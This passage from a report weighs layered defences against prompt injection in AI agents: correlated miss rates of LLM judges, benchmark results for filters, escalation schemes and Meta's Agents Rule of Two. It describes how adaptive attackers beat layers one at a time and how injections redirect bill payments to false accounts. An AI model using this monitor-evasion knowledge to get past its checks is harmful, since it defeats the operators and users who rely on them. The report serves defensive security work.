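attacks missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent layers. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, both miss a share of 0.01 + 0.09ρ. If each layer also blocks 5% of harmless tasks, at least one layer blocks a share of 0.0975 − 0.0475ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between their wrongful blocks.

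| Layers | Attacks missed | Harmless tasks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 95% |
| Two, independent errors | 1% | 90.25% |
| Two, correlation of 0.43 | 4.9% | 92.3% |
| Two, identical errors | 10% | 95% |
| Two, identical misses but no shared false alarms | 10% | 90% |

The last row is the worst for the operator, who loses twice as many harmless tasks and stops no more attacks. This can happen because layers that miss the same attacks can still raise false alarms on different tasks.

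### Which layers fail together

A correlation of 0.43 is realistic for two LLM-based checkers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of 174 fixed rules and several LLM judges on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The rules look for patterns in the text of a proposed action, while the judges read the action and give a verdict.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
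|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang also converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(share missed by both) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added only about a third of a layer. The rules and the judge together were worth about 2.1 layers. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one.

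Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% on a stricter count, but the new rules caught none of the attacks that the groups of three judges had missed. An operator who already has a judge should therefore choose a next layer that catches attacks the judge misses, even if that layer's own score is mediocre.

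These results come from actions written in advance, with no attacker adapting to the checks. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in a field they weren't written for. Even if its errors were independent of the judges', a layer with that miss rate would stop only about half of the attacks that get past them. On another team's collection of risky code, the rules' errors were about midway between independent of the judges' errors and fully overlapping with them.

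Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers, but they tested defences against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One of them, a guard model that classifies requests and answers, cut attack success from 74% to 3% by itself. Five of the other six made no clear difference. All seven together refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% expected from their separate results. Four of the safeguards had thresholds that blocked only 1% of ordinary instructions, so a low false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless text doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

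An attacker may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work in which McKenzie and colleagues broke a pipeline of safeguards this way. If two independent layers each let 10% of attempts through, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 100 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep the wording that got past the other, needs only about 20. Explanations of blocked actions should therefore go to the user or the operator, not to whoever sent the email.

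A filter, a trained model and an LLM judge would all fail against the false-account attack, despite their different designs, because none of them has information about who owns the account. A list of saved payees would help more than any number of additional judges.

### Experiments on combinations

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports how well training and prompting worked together against TAP, an adaptive attack. TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections, and 6.2% of the time when the prompt also included a warning. With the same warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against the older Gemini 2.0, so the combination did 4.6 percentage points better than the warning alone. This is only a rough estimate of the gain, because the two models also differ in other ways. The figures don't cover utility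 or running time.

The AutoDojo results from Ma and colleagues do show the effect on utility. They added system-level defences to models that already resisted most injections, and gave the adaptive attacker six rounds against each combination. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Agent | Clean tasks completed (of 57) | Adaptive attacks that succeeded (of 389) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 7 |
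| Claude Haiku 4.5 with DRIFT | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with CaMeL | 30 | 7 |

With DRIFT, the Haiku agent completed 14 fewer tasks and resisted one more attack. With CaMeL, the GPT agent also completed 14 fewer tasks, but it resisted 27 more attacks, which might be worthwhile for an agent that handles money. A longer search might have found more attacks that work on Haiku without DRIFT, giving DRIFT more to stop. Even so, an operator with a resistant model should measure how many more attacks a second layer stops before accepting such a large loss.

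Combining more defences has produced larger reductions, though from weaker starting points. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 73.2% with no defence, 41.0% with a content filter, 23.4% when structured prompts were added, and 8.7% with the complete framework. These figures are cumulative, so they don't measure how well the later layers would work alone. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, signed messages, screening, fixed permissions and anomaly detection together cut attack success in a group of agents from 31.2% to 4.2%, while adding about 5% to running time. Some of the attacks that still succeeded had structures that were new to the screening classifier.

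*LivePI* (2026) tested a two-layer defence on an agent with real email accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet, all controlled by the testers. One layer looks for suspicious patterns in the prompt, and the other applies fixed rules to each tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. The agent made 899 tool calls across 123 ordinary tasks, and the defence sent eight of them to a person and blocked one. Interruptions were therefore rare, but the rules targeted the benchmark's own attacks and left many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks unrestricted.

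A single well-chosen defence is sometimes enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against attackers who tried to make a model reveal secrets. A filter on the model's output, used alone, prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. A stack of defences that relied on the model still allowed leaks, but the worst had a severity score of 0.10, compared with at least 0.9 for each of those defences alone.

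Few of these experiments let an attacker search repeatedly for a way past the whole combination. The tests by Google and by Ma and colleagues are the best evidence, but neither shows that a combination achieves all three goals.

### Matching the check to the possible harm

Operators can limit the loss of time and utility by not checking harmless actions. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that never checks tool calls that only read data. For a call that changes something or sends data out, it checks the sensitive parameters, such as the recipient of a payment. The value of each sensitive parameter must normally come from the user's request, an authenticated source that the user named, or the user's own protected records. A model chooses the rule for each parameter before it reads any outside text, and ordinary code enforces the rule.

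On AgentDyn, a GPT-4o-mini agent with ROPE completed 36.7% of clean tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. Attack success fell from 49.6% without a defence to 0.3% with ROPE. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that careful selection can recover much of the utility that stricter rules lose. However, a mistake in selection can expose private data, because a web page request that looks harmless can carry that data to an attacker in its address.

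*SafeHarness* (2026) varies how thoroughly it checks each tool call. Fixed rules give the call a risk score from 0 to 1, such as 0.95 for deleting a database. The software runs low-risk calls immediately and blocks those with the highest scores. An LLM judge examines the rest, and if it is uncertain, a further analysis checks whether the user's request or an injection caused the call.

This kind of escalation changes the two-layer calculation. Suppose the cheap layer approves whatever it considers harmless and sends only the rest to a judge. With the same error rates and independent errors, the system misses

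10% + 90% × 10% = 19%

of attacks, because fooling either layer is enough. It blocks only 5% × 5% = 0.25% of harmless tasks. Escalation therefore saves time and preserves utility, but it can't be more secure than sending everything to the judge. To come close, the cheap layer must approve only what it is almost certain about. If it missed 1% of attacks and sent half of all harmless tasks to the judge, the system would miss 10.9% of attacks and block 2.5% of harmless tasks.

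*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. Before the agent reads anything, an LLM turns the user's request into a graph of the expected tool calls and the expected source of each parameter. Code approves calls that match the graph. A judge scores the others, and the software then approves them, blocks them or asks the user.

Liang and colleagues compared SIEVE with a version that sends every monitored action to the judge. SIEVE took an average of 2.07 seconds per task, compared with 2.74 seconds for the other version, and both completed 97.5% of clean tasks. Because this comparison used only clean tasks, it doesn't show whether sending fewer actions to the judge let more attacks through.

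SIEVE's overall results are among the best for a combination of defences. On the benchmark that Weng and colleagues made for ARGUS, attack success fell from 33.1% to 5.9%, and the agent completed 39 of 40 clean tasks, down from all 40. Attack success rose to 7.5% when an attacker who knew the judge's scoring method could rewrite each injection once. An attacker with hundreds of attempts might do much better. The timings leave out the wait for a real person because a simulated user answered the requests for confirmation.

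In the bill errand, SIEVE's code couldn't verify an account number from the free text of an email, so the judge would have to assess the payment. The final score also reflects the tool's risk, which is 1.0 for a money transfer and 0.1 for reading a file. If the request's relevance and the source's reliability both scored 0.5, a transfer would need the maximum score from the judge to be approved automatically, compared with 0.87 for reading a file. Otherwise, the software would either block the payment or ask the user to confirm it. Asking the user might expose the false account number, if they know the real one.

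All 19 attacks that succeeded against SIEVE in the standard test had the same cause. The user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. Neither the code nor the judge had the genuine instructions to compare with the attacker's.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes a simpler approach, which restricts what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

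- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval, because a serious attack also needs all three. To steal private mail, for instance, an injection has to reach the agent, and the agent has to have access to the mail and be able to send it out.

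An assistant that pays bills from email needs all three properties, so the rule forces the developer to give something up:

| Property removed or restricted | What the assistant can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Pay bills from trusted senders | Automatic payment of bills from unfamiliar companies |
| Sensitive access | Look up companies on the web | Any help with the inbox or the bank account |
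| Outside actions | Read any bill and prepare the payment | Payment without the user's approval |

The restriction on outside actions can be partial. Meta would let its example assistant email trusted recipients without approval, and an agent that handles bills could likewise pay saved payees automatically. An agent may also switch properties during a session. It could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. Switching wouldn't help with a bill, because the agent has to read the email before it pays.

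The rule is easy to explain and works however an injection is worded, as long as the restrictions hold. But developers still face an explicit choice between less capable agents and more waiting, so the rule doesn't avoid the trade-off. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it, that an agent may still give misleading answers, and that approval is poorly suited to agents that run in the background. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other defences.

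### Combinations in use

AI companies also recommend or use several layers of defence. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do. It advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. This advice is for companies that run agents, so it doesn't show which defences OpenAI's own agents use.

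Chen and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as protected by several strong proprietary defences. They report that their SecPO model matched its security under up to 800 attempts per task, although they estimate that GPT-5.5 is at least 100 times larger. If they are right, a company can't assume that a product with more layers of defence is safer than a single well-trained model.

In its paper on Gemini, Google treats training as one layer of a wider defence. Anthropic's additional safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 helped against repeated attacks in a graphical interface, but most of the attacked cases were still vulnerable.

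Meta prefers conventional software controls and human approval for now, but is researching whether oversight agents could give the approval instead. This would remove the wait for a person, but it would also replace an independent check with a second model. Yang found overlap between LLM judges, which suggests that the overseer might miss some of the same attacks as the agent.
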